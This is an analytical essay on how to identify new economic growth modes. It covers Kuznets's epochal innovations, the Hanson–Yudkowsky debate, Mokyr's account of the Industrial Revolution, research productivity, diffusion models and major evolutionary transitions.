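The economist Simon Kuznets proposed an early version of the criterion in his Nobel lecture, *Modern Economic Growth* (1971). He suggested dividing economic history into epochs and identifying each by an "epochal innovation", a major breakthrough in human knowledge that became a dominant source of growth over a long period and spread to a substantial part of the world. He argued that the epochal innovation of the epoch that began in the late eighteenth century was the use of modern science as the basis of technology. He listed Watt's steam engine, electric power and the internal combustion engine as major inventions within that epoch, so none of them counts as an epochal innovation on its own.

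He also described how science could keep growth going. Mass use of an invention creates a surplus that can pay for more research. Mass use also leads to better scientific instruments and shows how natural processes behave under the stress of industrial production, so he thought of many factories as laboratories. But he considered technology necessary but not sufficient for growth. Large steam and electric plants were incompatible with family enterprise, illiteracy and slavery, and societies had to replace these before they could use the new technology fully.

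Kuznets inferred the epochal innovation from its effects. He reasoned that growth and structural change had sped up so much that some new source must have caused them. He conceded that dividing history into epochs was "a complicated intellectual choice". Since his definition includes sustained growth, nobody can apply it until the growth has happened. He faced this difficulty himself in 1971. Many developed countries had grown unusually fast for two decades, and he could not tell whether science had increased what was possible, whether these countries were recovering from depression and war, or whether American policy had been temporarily favourable. He also wondered whether space travel might begin another epoch. Growth in the rich countries slowed within a few years.

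### Yudkowsky's ranking and Hanson's test

Yudkowsky treats natural selection and human thought as two ways of finding good designs among an enormous number of possible ones. The search usually produces new products, such as cats or steam engines, without changing the search method. Products can make further products easier to find, so they accumulate faster and faster, but a better hammer doesn't improve its inventor's brain. Changes to the method itself are rare, and Yudkowsky thinks each one begins a new epoch. This criterion doesn't depend on growth figures.

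In *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, a reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson sorted Yudkowsky's examples into three levels, from the most important to the least:

1. The process that does the searching: natural selection, then human brains with culture, and possibly in future a fully general AI.
2. Improvements in how such a process works: cells and sex in biology, writing and science among people.
3. Ordinary innovations that open the way to other innovations.

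Hanson pointed out that Yudkowsky had given no theoretical argument for this order, but he thought we could check it against history. If the order is right, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture. Cells, sex, writing and science should have brought much smaller jumps, and everything else even smaller ones.

Hanson first tested the ranking against the fossil record. On one list of the record's main events, the first cells appeared 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like chains of simple cells 3.5 billion, complex single cells 1.8 billion, possibly sexual reproduction 1.1 billion, and animals 0.6 billion. Perhaps two of these five belong to the second level and none to the first, and the arrival of human culture is much less noticeable in the record. A commenter replied that humans are easy to notice, since North America's large animals disappeared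 at roughly the time people arrived. The test is also weak because natural selection must have been operating before there were cells to fossilise, so human culture is the only first-level event the record could show. Hanson said only that the fossils don't strongly support the ranking.

His evidence about growth is more relevant. He observed that the last three transitions (to humans, farming and industry) were of similar size, whereas the ranking implies that the first was by far the largest. On his figures, growth became about 150 times faster with the first foragers, a smaller jump than farming brought, although that number relies on his loose comparison with animal brains. Comparing farming with industry avoids that problem and also counts against Yudkowsky. Domesticating plants looks like an ordinary innovation, and science belongs to the second level, yet farming brought a larger jump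 than industry did. However, the radiocarbon evidence casts doubt on how much farming raised the growth rate.

Hanson also disputed the causes that the ranking seemed to imply. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little for farming, so he thought it more plausible that farming led to writing. He thought farming arose as people gradually became more skilled with plants and animals, until they knew enough to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without being especially useful, so he guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy. Yudkowsky had written only that writing and science shaped the course of history, and Hanson added the link to farming and industry to have something to test.

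The test counts against using depth to predict the size of a jump in growth, but it covers too few cases to show that depth doesn't matter. The ranking is about how quickly a search process improves designs, and neither writer had a way to measure that. Hanson agreed that changes to the method are probably stronger than ordinary innovations, other things being equal, but he thought that an AI able to alter its own method might still lack the wisdom to do so usefully.

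### Bursts of growth that faded

Societies that came close to sustained growth and then lost it are a better test. In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, the sociologist Jack Goldstone (2002) calls their periods of growth efflorescences, and rejects the view that premodern economies had only slow growth and periodic crises. In an efflorescence, population and living standards both rise for a sustained period, cities grow and technology improves. This differs from the aftermath of a plague, when living standards rise because population has fallen. His examples include medieval Europe, Qing China and the Dutch Golden Age.

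Income figures show the same pattern. *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, reports that income per head grew in Renaissance Italy, in Holland between about 1588 and 1672, and in Sweden during the seventeenth century. All three bursts faded, but Britain's growth began to pick up in the late seventeenth century and kept going. A useful criterion should identify what the other three lacked, preferably from evidence available while they were still getting richer.

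### Knowing why techniques work

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and one of the 2025 prizewinners, explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge is knowing how to do something, such as smelting iron. Propositional knowledge is knowledge of nature, including the regularities that explain why smelting works. For most of history, people had a great deal of prescriptive knowledge but little propositional knowledge to explain it. For example, they made iron without metallurgy and farmed without soil science.

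He also distinguishes macro inventions, which are radical breakthroughs such as the windmill, the printing press and the mechanical clock, from micro inventions, the small improvements that make a breakthrough useful. Before the Industrial Revolution, macro inventions were sporadic and did not lead to continuing improvement. Craftsmen kept refining existing techniques, but without new ideas they soon ran into diminishing returns. Someone who doesn't know why a machine works can't easily tell which changes to it are hopeless, so people with money to invest were as likely to spend it on perpetual motion machines or artificial gold as on something that could work.

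Innovation changed when knowledge of which techniques work and knowledge of why they work began to improve each other. Artisans found techniques by trial and error, and natural philosophers tried to explain why they worked. The explanations suggested further techniques, some of which yielded better instruments, and people used these to observe more things that needed explaining. Mokyr traces this exchange to what he calls the Industrial Enlightenment, in which people surveyed craft practices, looked for the general principles behind them, and brought theorists and makers into contact. In the Academy's account, the decisive period was the first decades of the nineteenth century rather than the early takeoff, because the exchange then became strong enough to sustain growth. By about 1870, science influenced almost every branch of industry.

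Mokyr adds two more conditions. A society needs people with the skill to build what others design, and it must let new techniques displace old ones. In 1561, for example, the city council of Nuremberg, influenced by a guild, attacked a coppersmith who had invented an improved lathe. The Academy says at least one of the three conditions was missing wherever earlier progress failed to last. The table summarises its cases.

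| Society | Strengths | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient Greece and Rome | Philosophy, geometry, architecture | Practical use of theory in farming, textiles and power |
| Medieval Europe | Heavy plough, windmills, crop rotation | Understanding of why these worked |
| China, ahead of Europe until the 14th century | Blast furnaces, textiles, ships, clocks | Open science and competition, free of control by the court |
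| Renaissance Europe | Classical theory and many technical manuals | Enough skilled mechanics to build the designs |
| Dutch Republic | Skilled people and market-friendly institutions | Lasting contact between makers and students of nature |
| France in the Enlightenment | The centre of the new ideas | As many skilled artisans and engineers as Britain |
| Britain | All three conditions | – |

The table shows a weakness in this explanation. The three conditions are so broad that historians, who already know which societies stopped growing, can easily find something missing in any of them. The clearest example is the Dutch, who had much of what Britain had. Mokyr attributes the end of their growth to a link between theory and practice that weakened over time. The evidence would be stronger if historians rated that link in many societies without knowing what happened to their growth. The Academy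 reports that statistical studies by Mokyr and others support his account, but there are few civilisations to compare.

Critics have also argued that science did little to guide the early Industrial Revolution, since few of its inventions came directly from scientific discoveries. Mokyr can answer that propositional knowledge is broader than science. It includes catalogues of observations, theories that later turned out to be wrong, and even the fact that a technique works. But by that definition every society has had some, since any potter knows which clays crack. The criterion therefore has to concern how much of this knowledge people have and how easily it passes between theorists and makers.

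Observers can check for a new way of producing innovations without waiting for growth figures. They should look at many industries and ask whether inventors can predict which versions of a technique will fail, whether problems in workshops lead to new theories, and whether workshops can build what theorists propose. *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?* (Goldstone, 2015) describes what needs explaining as innovation on a broad front, from energy and transport to the organisation of government, not just higher output of a few goods such as iron or cotton. An observer in Britain in 1760 would probably have found mixed evidence. One in 1840 would have found much more, even though the growth figures still covered too short a period to show whether the speedup would last.

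The criterion works much less well for farming. Early farmers had no theory of heredity or soil, so knowing why techniques work can't be what started that mode. Farming plausibly did bring a new way of producing innovations, because farmers who kept seed from their best plants were running a breeding trial with each harvest, but little evidence bears on this. The argument also requires a looser description than Mokyr's, one that covers both a farmer choosing seed and a chemist testing a theory, and such a description may cover many other things too.

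### Inventions of methods of invention

The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead made a similar argument before Mokyr. In *The Nineteenth Century*, a chapter of *Science and the Modern World*, he wrote that the century's greatest invention was "the invention of the method of invention". Writing took about a thousand years to develop and the steam engine about a hundred, and when writing became common, people did not expect a next step. In the nineteenth century, change became quick and deliberate, and people came to expect it. Whitehead thought that a scientific idea is a long way from a usable product, and that the new method was a disciplined way to get from one to the other by attacking one difficulty after another. He gave much of the credit to German universities and technological schools, which trained professionals and so did not have to wait for an occasional genius.

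This makes professional research a good candidate for what is new about the industrial mode, but it arrived too late to explain why growth started. Whitehead places the start of the Industrial Revolution in England, before the Germans worked out the method, and Bouscasse and colleagues date the beginning of English productivity growth to about 1600. Research could still explain why growth continued.

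In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) later used the phrase more narrowly, calling hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing". Breeders fertilise maize plants with their own pollen for four or more years, discarding the poor ones, until they have pure lines. These lines are weak, but crossing two unrelated ones restores the vigour, and a few of the crosses yield markedly more than ordinary maize. At first the seed was too expensive to sell, because the weak parent plants bore so little of it. In 1918 Donald Jones, at an experiment station in Connecticut, solved this by proposing that breeders use two hybrids as the parents instead. No single hybrid suited the whole country, so breeders had to repeat the process for each region, and southern farmers got good hybrids years after farmers in Iowa.

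Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, put the advantage of hybrids over older varieties at roughly 15 to 20 percent. A gain of that size across a whole economy would be a one-time rise in output equal to five or six years of growth at 3 percent, and corn is only one crop. Breeders could go on producing better hybrids, so the method's total benefit was larger than that first gain. Even so, Moser (2021), in the *Introduction* to a volume on agricultural research, reports that agricultural output more than doubled over fifty years with scarcely any change in inputs. A doubling in fifty years is 1.4 percent a year, which is good productivity growth but far too slow to count as a new growth mode.

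Other industries have had similar inventions. Darby and Zucker, in *Grilichesian Breakthroughs*, connect biotechnology with recombinant DNA, a way of combining genes from different organisms, and nanotechnology with scanning probe microscopes, which can show individual atoms. They argue that such methods often raise productivity growth in particular industries far above the average. But American output per person has grown at a steady rate since 1820, with no visible permanent increase from professional research, hybrid corn, recombinant DNA or the scanning probe microscope.

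Evenson and Kislev's account of plant breeding suggests a reason. Evenson and Kislev (2005), in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, treat research as drawing at random from the varieties that existing plants and techniques make possible. Each cross is one draw, and the breeder keeps the best. If the values of the varieties follow an exponential distribution, the best of *n* crosses should exceed the least valuable variety by

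*m* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

where *m* is the average gain from a single cross. Ten crosses give 2.9*m*, a hundred give 5.2*m* and a thousand give 7.5*m*. Each tenfold increase in effort adds about the same amount, so a breeder who keeps making crosses from the same stock soon gets very little for the trouble.

The solution is what Evenson and Kislev call recharge. Other researchers collect wild relatives of a crop, cross different species or prepare promising parent plants, which improves the whole range of varieties that breeders can produce. In the Green Revolution, which brought high-yielding crops to poor countries from the 1960s, international research centres employed less than 5 percent of the scientists but made the crosses behind 36 percent of the new varieties. Another 20 percent had a parent from one of the centres. Recharge relates to ordinary breeding much as macro inventions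 relate to micro inventions. A method of invention also provides a recharge, but only once, and growth needs repeated recharges.

### Falling research productivity

Research on the whole economy points the same way. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published estimates of research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate of productivity divided by the number of effective researchers. They counted effective researchers by dividing research spending by skilled workers' wages. They found that research productivity in the United States had halved about every 13 years, while research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s. By the time of the study, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

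The definition accounts for part of the decline. If Philippon is right that productivity rises by a constant amount each year, a research team that adds the same amount every year will show a falling growth rate even though it is no worse at its work. The rest of the decline needs another explanation, because American productivity has risen much less than 23-fold since the 1930s and its yearly gains have not kept pace with research effort.

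In the idea production function, falling research productivity means that φ is below 1, as long as researchers don't duplicate each other's work more as their number grows. The steady growth rate then depends on λ, φ and how fast the number of researchers grows, but not on δ. A better research method that raises δ once and for all therefore doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

The effect can still be large for a while. Suppose that the number of researchers doubles every 13 years, just enough to keep technology growing at 1.8 percent a year, and that a new method makes every researcher ten times as productive overnight. Technology at first grows ten times as fast. But faster progress uses up the easy discoveries faster, and after 13 years the growth rate is less than twice its old level. It then drifts back to 1.8 percent. Technology ends up a little over twice as advanced as it would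 otherwise have been. This is a very large level effect and not a new mode, although it would look like a new mode in the first five years.

In this model, a new way of producing innovations can raise growth permanently if it raises φ, so that discoveries help later research more than before, or if it lets research effort grow faster. Mokyr's exchange between theory and practice could have raised φ. Whitehead's professional schools came closer to speeding up the growth of research effort, since they let a society train as many researchers as it would pay for. That may be their main contribution to growth, and it would explain why their effect doesn't show up as more discoveries per researcher.

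Research effort can't grow faster than the workforce indefinitely if people have to do the research. If one worker in a hundred is a researcher, the number of researchers doubles every 13 years and the workforce stays the same size, everyone will be a researcher in less than 90 years. The growth rate of technology would then fall unless φ rose or machines took over some of the research.

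## A faster way of spreading innovations

Better methods of invention have had little visible effect on the long-run growth rate, and Hanson thinks the great accelerations had a different source. By the fourth criterion, a new growth mode begins when existing innovations start reaching new users much faster than before. Kuznets also required an epochal innovation to spread widely, but he saw the breakthrough as the innovation being spread, whereas Hanson sees it as a better way of spreading innovations.

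### Hanson's four accelerations

In his 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counts four jumps in the rate of innovation, beginning with the origin of life. He attributes all of them to "better ways to diffuse, as opposed to create, innovations". He finds it odd that he is surest about the oldest.

| Acceleration | What spread innovations better | Rise in the growth rate | Hanson's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
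| Life | Reproduction under natural selection | From almost zero | "clearly" |
| Humans | Copying other people's behaviour | 120-fold | "somewhat clearly" |
| Farming | A connected network of travel, trade and conquest | 240-fold | "plausibly, though hardly surely" |
| Industry | Long-distance networks of experts | 60-fold | "least certain" |

He describes the last three mechanisms more fully in *A History Of Foom* on Overcoming Bias. Chimpanzees copy one another better than most animals do, but not well enough for improvements to accumulate. The quality of copying could matter a great deal. Suppose a group invents one new skill in each generation and passes on 80 percent of the skills it has. Its stock will level off at about five skills. If it passes on 99 percent, the stock will level off at about a hundred, even though its members are no more inventive.

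Hanson thinks farming sped up growth because domesticated seeds and animals could spread along long trade routes. A farmer could plant better wheat more easily than a forager could learn a neighbour's hunting technique. Settled farmers were also easier for traders to find, could use heavier equipment and lived closer together.

Hanson's account of industry starts with agriculture, where he says productivity first rose, with little help from machines. Farmers with scientific interests ran many small trials and shared the results through societies, journals and meetings with people who grew similar crops in similar conditions elsewhere. He thinks these networks of specialists spread improvements much faster than the trade in seeds had. The networks suited machines even better, because a machine depends less on local conditions and its owner doesn't need to understand how it was improved.

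The account of farming assumes that seeds work in many environments. Breeders had to adapt hybrid corn region by region, which suggests that this isn't always true. Wheat and barley did spread across much of Eurasia, but not every improvement to them would have spread as widely. The general claim also has a problem, because Hanson himself says that language, writing and electronic communication didn't change the growth rate when they appeared, even though they all help ideas to spread.

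### The growth of scientific journals

Hanson's numerical evidence concerns industry, and his figures come from *Little Science, Big Science*, a 1963 book by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. Between about 1650 and 1750, scientific journals and societies both doubled in number roughly every 30 years. From about 1750, journals doubled every 15 years, a pace that the whole economy reached only much later. At that rate, journals would multiply a thousandfold in 150 years, while an economy doubling once a century, as world product did around 1750, would not quite triple.

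Pendlebury writes in *Science's Go-Go Growth* that Price gave a doubling time of 10 to 15 years and knew that such growth could not continue forever. But according to a 2018 review quoted in *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2021), the literature still doubles every 15 years on average.

Hanson inferred that the older economy spread seeds and artefacts from place to place, through people with little specialisation, while the new one spread knowledge through networks organised by subject. He thought the evidence supported this "only weakly", and he was right to be cautious. Price's other measures grew at different rates, with important discoveries doubling every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. With so many measures, one was likely to match industry's growth rate. Hanson's two fits also give different rates for industry, which doubles every 15 years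 in one and every 6.3 in the other.

Counting journals also doesn't separate the spread of innovations from invention. An article both reports a discovery and carries it to readers, so a rising number of journals fits Whitehead's account of professional research as well as it fits Hanson's account of diffusion.

### What a shorter delay does to growth

A small model with illustrative numbers can show when faster spreading changes the growth rate. Let A be the best technology anyone has, and suppose the rest of the economy uses technology that is T years old. Economists call T the adoption lag.

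In the simplest version, inventors improve A by 2 percent a year whatever everyone else is using. With a lag of T years, technology in general use is e^(−0.02T) times as good as the best, which is 37 percent for a lag of 50 years and 82 percent for a lag of 10. Cutting the lag from 50 years to 10 therefore makes the economy about 2.2 times as productive as it would have been. If the cut takes 40 years, growth runs at 4 percent over that period, because the economy absorbs two years' worth of inventions each year. Growth then returns to 2 percent, so this is a level effect, though an observer partway through might well believe that a new mode had begun.

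Suppose instead that inventors build on the technology in general use, since that is what they know and can buy. The yearly addition to the best technology is then

dA/dt = c × A(t − T)

where c is a constant. If A grows at a steady rate g, technology that is T years old is e^(−gT) times as good as the best, so dividing both sides by A gives

g = c × e^(−gT)

The growth rate appears on both sides because a delay leaves technology further behind the best when growth is fast. Technology that is 50 years old is 61 percent as good as the best if growth is 1 percent a year, but only 8 percent as good if growth is 5 percent. The constant c is the maximum growth rate, reached when there is no lag, and is 0.1 a year in the table.

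| Adoption lag | Growth if inventors don't depend on technology in use | Growth if they build on it | Doubling time if they build on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 2% | 1.1% | 63 years |
| 100 years | 2% | 1.7% | 40 years |
| 50 years | 2% | 2.7% | 26 years |
| 10 years | 2% | 5.7% | 12 years |
| None | 2% | 10% | 7 years |

So faster spreading can permanently raise the growth rate, provided that it gives inventors more to work with. The most it can do is remove the lag entirely, which multiplies growth by e^(gT), the ratio of the best technology to the technology in use. For this to explain industry's 57-fold jump, the best technology of the farming era would have had to support 57 times as much output as the technology other inventors were using. That is almost six doublings, which took farmers about 5,000 years. The same calculation for the start of farming gives a delay of about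 1.9 million years, nearly the whole forager era.

Delays that long make sense only if most ideas never arrived. Hanson proposes roughly this for farming when he describes a change from a disconnected network to a connected one. In Kremer's simplest equation, technology grows in proportion to the number of inventors who can learn from one another. Joining a hundred equal, isolated regions would then make growth in each a hundred times faster, because each would gain the inventors of the other ninety-nine. Connecting people for the first time can therefore have a far larger effect than speeding up messages between people already in touch.

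The model with a lag also depends on an exact assumption, that new inventions are proportional to the technology in use (φ = 1 in the idea production function). Falling research productivity suggests that φ is below 1. If so, and if the number of inventors grows at a fixed rate n, long-run growth is λn/(1 − φ) whatever the lag, and a shorter lag raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. In a Malthusian economy, however, better technology supports more people, some of whom become inventors, so a one-time improvement in spreading can still speed up later growth.

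### Economists' models of spreading ideas

Some published models make diffusion the whole source of growth. Lucas and Moll (2014), in *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time*, describe an economy in which people differ only in how productive they are. Each person divides their time between producing and searching. A searcher now and then observes someone else at random, and adopts that person's productivity if it is higher. When the economy grows steadily, its growth rate is

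g = θ × (average meetings per person per year)

The number θ describes how common very productive people are. Lucas and Moll set it at 0.5, which fits the spread of American earnings. At that value, doubling an already high productivity level cuts the number of people above it to a quarter. Growth of 2 percent a year then requires each person to observe someone else only about once every 25 years on average, and people learn nothing from some of those meetings because the other person is less productive. If meetings became twice as frequent, the growth rate would double.

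Growth never stops in this economy because Lucas and Moll assume an inexhaustible stock of good ideas. Taken literally, this means that someone at the start already knows everything anyone will ever learn. Lucas and Moll offer a less strange version, in which people also draw new ideas from an outside source. As long as this sometimes happens, its frequency doesn't affect the long-run growth rate. They conclude that diffusion, not innovation, drives growth.

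That conclusion is stronger than the model can support. The outside source can keep growth going by itself only if it also holds an unlimited supply of very good ideas that get no harder to find. If neither the initial stock nor the outside source has such a supply, growth stops. Perla and Tonetti (2014), in *Equilibrium Imitation and Growth*, likewise derive growth from unproductive firms imitating better ones. In a later paper with Jess Benhabib, *The Growth Dynamics of Innovation, Diffusion, and the Technology Frontier* (2014), they point out that growth can't continue forever without new ideas if the best existing technology is finite.

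Diffusion plays a smaller role in models that include invention. Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti (2021), in *Reconciling Models of Diffusion and Innovation*, let firms choose whether to invent, copy or simply produce. In their model, long-run growth equals the fastest rate at which inventing firms improve. Copying keeps the other firms from falling too far behind, and it affects growth only by changing how much firms gain from inventing, for example when inventors can charge for licences.

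Buera and Oberfield (2020), in *The Global Diffusion of Ideas*, combine invention and copying in a single formula. The productivity of a new idea is

q = z × q′^β

where z is the inventor's own contribution, q′ is the productivity of someone the inventor has learned from, and β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0, inventors learn nothing from others. As β approaches 1, the insight from others counts almost in full. With β at one half, learning from a producer who is four times as productive makes the new idea twice as good.

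Suppose that the number of new ideas grows at a rate γ. Output per head then grows at

γ / ((1 − β) × θ)

Here θ has a different meaning than in Lucas and Moll's equation, and a higher value means that outstanding ideas are rarer. If new ideas suddenly arrive twice as often, the economy reaches a permanently higher level, but growth returns to its old rate. Opening a country to trade has the same effect, because its producers learn from better foreign ones for a while and then catch up. By contrast, raising β from 0.5 to 0.75 permanently doubles the growth rate.

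This makes the fourth criterion more precise. An economy can spread ideas faster by bringing people into contact more often or by making each contact more useful to the next inventor. Only the second raises β. Hanson's experts, who wrote in mathematics and Latin, may have done both. A shared notation lets a reader in another country build on a result without redoing the work, as well as hear about it sooner.

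These models give directly conflicting results on trade. Perla, Tonetti and Waugh (2021), in *Equilibrium Technology Diffusion, Trade, and Growth*, find that it permanently raises growth. In their model, exports and foreign competition widen the gap in profits between strong and weak firms, which gives weak firms more reason to copy. Buera and Oberfield trace part of the difference to an assumption about whether firms must pay a fixed cost to export. Lucas and Moll similarly warn that in their own work, assumptions about how people learn can greatly change the results even though no one can check them directly. In one variation of their model, people can't always learn from someone far ahead of them, and growth falls in proportion to the chance that they can.

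Buera and Oberfield tested their model on productivity data from many countries between 1962 and 2000. Trade and the learning that came with it accounted for more than a third of productivity growth in China, South Korea and Taiwan. That is a large effect, but these countries were catching up with richer ones, so it is consistent with a level effect, in which growth is faster only until a country reaches a higher level of productivity.

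### How long adoption takes

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010 that countries had adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. The lag varied widely between countries and was shorter for newer technologies. In the illustrative model, a 45-year lag gives growth of 2.8 percent a year. Buera and Oberfield also cite a finding by Comin and two other economists that technologies spread more slowly to places farther away.

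The adoption lag doesn't measure how much people use a technology once it has arrived. Comin and Martí Mestieri found that over the past two centuries, poor countries' adoption lags moved closer to those of rich countries, while the gap in how intensively they used the technologies widened. A country with a few telephones counts as having adopted the telephone, even if its inventors rarely use one. Technologies also spread slowly within countries, and especially unevenly in developing ones, where rural areas get them last.

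These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that shorter delays raise growth. If lags have been shrinking for two centuries and inventors build on what is in use, growth at the technological frontier should have risen. In the illustrative model, cutting the lag from 100 years to 50 raises growth from 1.7 to 2.7 percent. Yet Davidson describes growth in output per head in the leading economies as constant over the past 150 years.

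The claim could still hold if ideas became harder to find at about the same rate as they began to spread faster, but that would be a coincidence. A simpler explanation is that ideas mostly began to spread faster among people who were not inventing. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, assembled a worldwide record of innovations from Wikipedia articles, using language models to identify the time and place of each. They found that innovation was far more concentrated than population or output, and that through much of history a single continent or a few countries produced more than half of it. Wikipedia probably covers European inventions better than others, so the true concentration may be lower. If the finding is even roughly right, the delay that matters for growth is the time ideas take to pass between inventors, which may have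 been short for a long time.

### Collective brains

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna go further than Hanson and treat invention as a result of ideas spreading. They compare a society to a collective brain, in which ideas come from the connections between people rather than from exceptional individuals. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, an innovation doesn't need a particular innovator, just as a thought doesn't need a particular neuron. The rate of innovation depends on how many people learn from one another, how faithfully they copy, and how much their ideas differ.

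On this account, large advances usually come from luck or from combining existing ideas, and contact between groups increases the number of possible combinations. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, so ten isolated groups with ten different ideas each can form 450 pairs in total. Once the groups are in contact, their hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs, eleven times as many. Most pairs will be useless, so this is an upper bound on the gain, not a forecast. But it shows how spreading ideas can lead to more invention even if the method of inventing does not improve.

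This differs from the explanation of industrial growth given by Mokyr, who thinks it lasted because people learned why their techniques worked. The collective-brain researchers point to experiments in which people kept improving a solution by copying the better versions, without understanding why they worked. Both could be right about different periods. Copying without understanding describes early farmers well, but a chemist who wants a new dye gains a great deal from knowing which reactions are impossible.

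The Tasmanians' loss of bone tools fits the collective-brain account, since a small population with no outside contact has few people to learn from and few to replace a skilled teacher who dies. But it is one case, and Kremer's comparison of isolated regions can't separate the effect of having fewer inventors from the effect of having fewer people to copy, because his equation represents both with population size.

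### When copying also creates

A reader of Hanson's 2022 post objected that the distinction between creating and spreading innovations does not hold in his own examples. Reproduction makes imperfect copies, some of which do better than others, so natural selection both spreads old designs and produces new ones. People also change techniques slightly when they copy them, then choose which versions to keep. The reader thought Hanson had put too much weight on diffusion, and wanted to count improvements in coordination, such as cells, villages and markets, as a separate kind of breakthrough.

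A model by the economist Erzo Luttmer supports the objection. In Luttmer (2012), *Eventually, Noise and Imitation Implies Balanced Growth*, firms' productivity changes at random and firms sometimes imitate better ones. The economy grows faster than the average firm innovates, because firms that have had bad luck copy those that have had good luck. Lucas and Moll give the growth rate for a simple case as

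g = s × √(2a)

where s is the typical size of the random changes in a year and a is the number of chances to copy. With random changes of about 10 percent a year and one chance to copy every 50 years, growth is 2 percent. If either number is zero, growth is zero too. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of growth comes from copying, just as it makes no sense to ask what share of a field's area comes from its width.

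A criterion for a new growth mode, however, only has to identify what changed. In Luttmer's model, doubling the size of the random changes doubles growth, whereas doubling the chances to copy raises it by only 41 percent. A 60-fold jump from copying alone would need 3,600 times as many chances to copy. An economist who could measure the random changes and the chances to copy before and after a transition could say which was responsible.

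The speed of diffusion is easiest to measure when an innovation can be copied unchanged, as with a printed table, a chemical formula or a trained AI model, because the whole delay before other people use it is then due to diffusion. Measurement is much harder when adoption requires further invention. Southern farmers waited for hybrid corn partly because breeders had not yet produced hybrids suited to the South, so the measured adoption lag included years of research.

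Hanson's four cases differ in the same way. At the origin of life, copying and variation arrived together, so the third and fourth criteria pick out the same event. The two criteria are easier to separate in the human case. *Animal and human innovation* describes how counts of new behaviours in birds and primates rise with measures of brain enlargement. If other animals also invent things but accumulate few inventions, better copying may be what changed in humans. The same article cites Muthukrishna and Henrich's argument that the human brain grew large partly because social life and culture reinforced each other, so even in humans copying may have improved the ability to invent.

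Industry is the hardest of the four modes to assess. Hanson's amateur scientists ran more trials and also reported the results to farmers farther away, and both could have raised productivity. To separate the two effects, a historian would need to compare how fast yields rose in districts where farmers read the reports but ran no trials and in districts where they ran trials but belonged to no society.

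## Evolutionary transitions in how information is passed on

Under the fifth criterion, a new growth mode begins when living things gain a new way of storing information and passing it on, even if the information moves no faster than before. For example, a letter can carry the same advice as a spoken message just as fast, but it can also outlast both the sender and the messenger.

The idea comes from evolutionary biology. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published a book and a paper on how some lines of descent became more complex. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists the eight major transitions they identified. The last column of the table below applies a narrower definition that many biologists now prefer.

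| Before | After | New kind of individual? |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Replicating molecules in compartments | Yes |
| Separate replicators | Chromosomes | On some lists |
| RNA | DNA and protein | No |
| Prokaryotes (simple cells, such as bacteria) | Eukaryotes (complex cells with a nucleus) | Yes |
| Asexual populations | Sexual populations | No |
| Single-celled organisms | Multicellular organisms | Yes |
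| Solitary animals | Colonies | Yes |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | No, though some writers disagree |

*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry defined the transitions mainly as changes in how "information is stored and transmitted". For example, DNA took over from RNA as the main store of genetic information. They added that entities able to reproduce alone before a transition can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. The eukaryotic cell most likely arose when a bacterium began to live inside an archaeon, another kind of simple cell. The bacterium's descendants, mitochondria, supply human cells with energy but can't live outside them. Division of labour is another common feature. DNA stores information while proteins do most of the chemical work, and in an ant colony the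 queen lays eggs while the workers find food.

A transition can begin with a modest advantage. Chromosomes may have spread because genes that a cell copies together compete less with one another. Linked genes only later formed the networks that let organisms develop in new ways. According to *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, changes in inheritance matter because they alter what can evolve afterwards. Hanson makes much the same point about early farmers.

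Szathmáry revised the list in 2015. The new version, which appears in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, has seven transitions, from the first protocells to human societies with language. He merged some of the early entries, stopped counting sex separately, and added complex cells' acquisition of chloroplasts, which plants use to capture sunlight.

### Whether one principle unites the list

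Critics object that no single principle picks out these events. Daniel McShea and Carl Simpson called the transitions "miscellaneous". Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell noted that the original list omits changes in metabolism that transformed the planet, such as the photosynthesis that filled the air with oxygen. Other biologists' lists are quite different. Nick Lane's ten great inventions of evolution include photosynthesis, sight, warm blood and death, and Eugene Koonin's six transitions include viruses and the main groups of animals. The origin of the eukaryotic cell is the only event named directly in all three lists.

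Language is the hardest entry to defend, because no free-living creature lost its ability to reproduce outside a larger unit when people began to speak. Many biologists have therefore dropped the criterion about information and count only events that produced a new kind of individual, which excludes sex and language. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* defines an individual as a distinct physical entity whose parts depend on one another, work towards common reproduction and have little conflict. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* describes four cases as uncontroversial: protocells, eukaryotic cells, multicellular organisms, and colonies such as those of ants.

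The narrower definition is more coherent but of little use to economic history, which has no agreed example of a new individual. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes Andersson and Czárán's argument that a closed group of people, together with its culture, formed a higher-level unit more than half a million years ago, and possibly two million. The earlier date would match the start of Hanson's forager mode. But the two dates are more than six doublings of the forager economy apart, so the match is weak evidence that the new unit started the mode.

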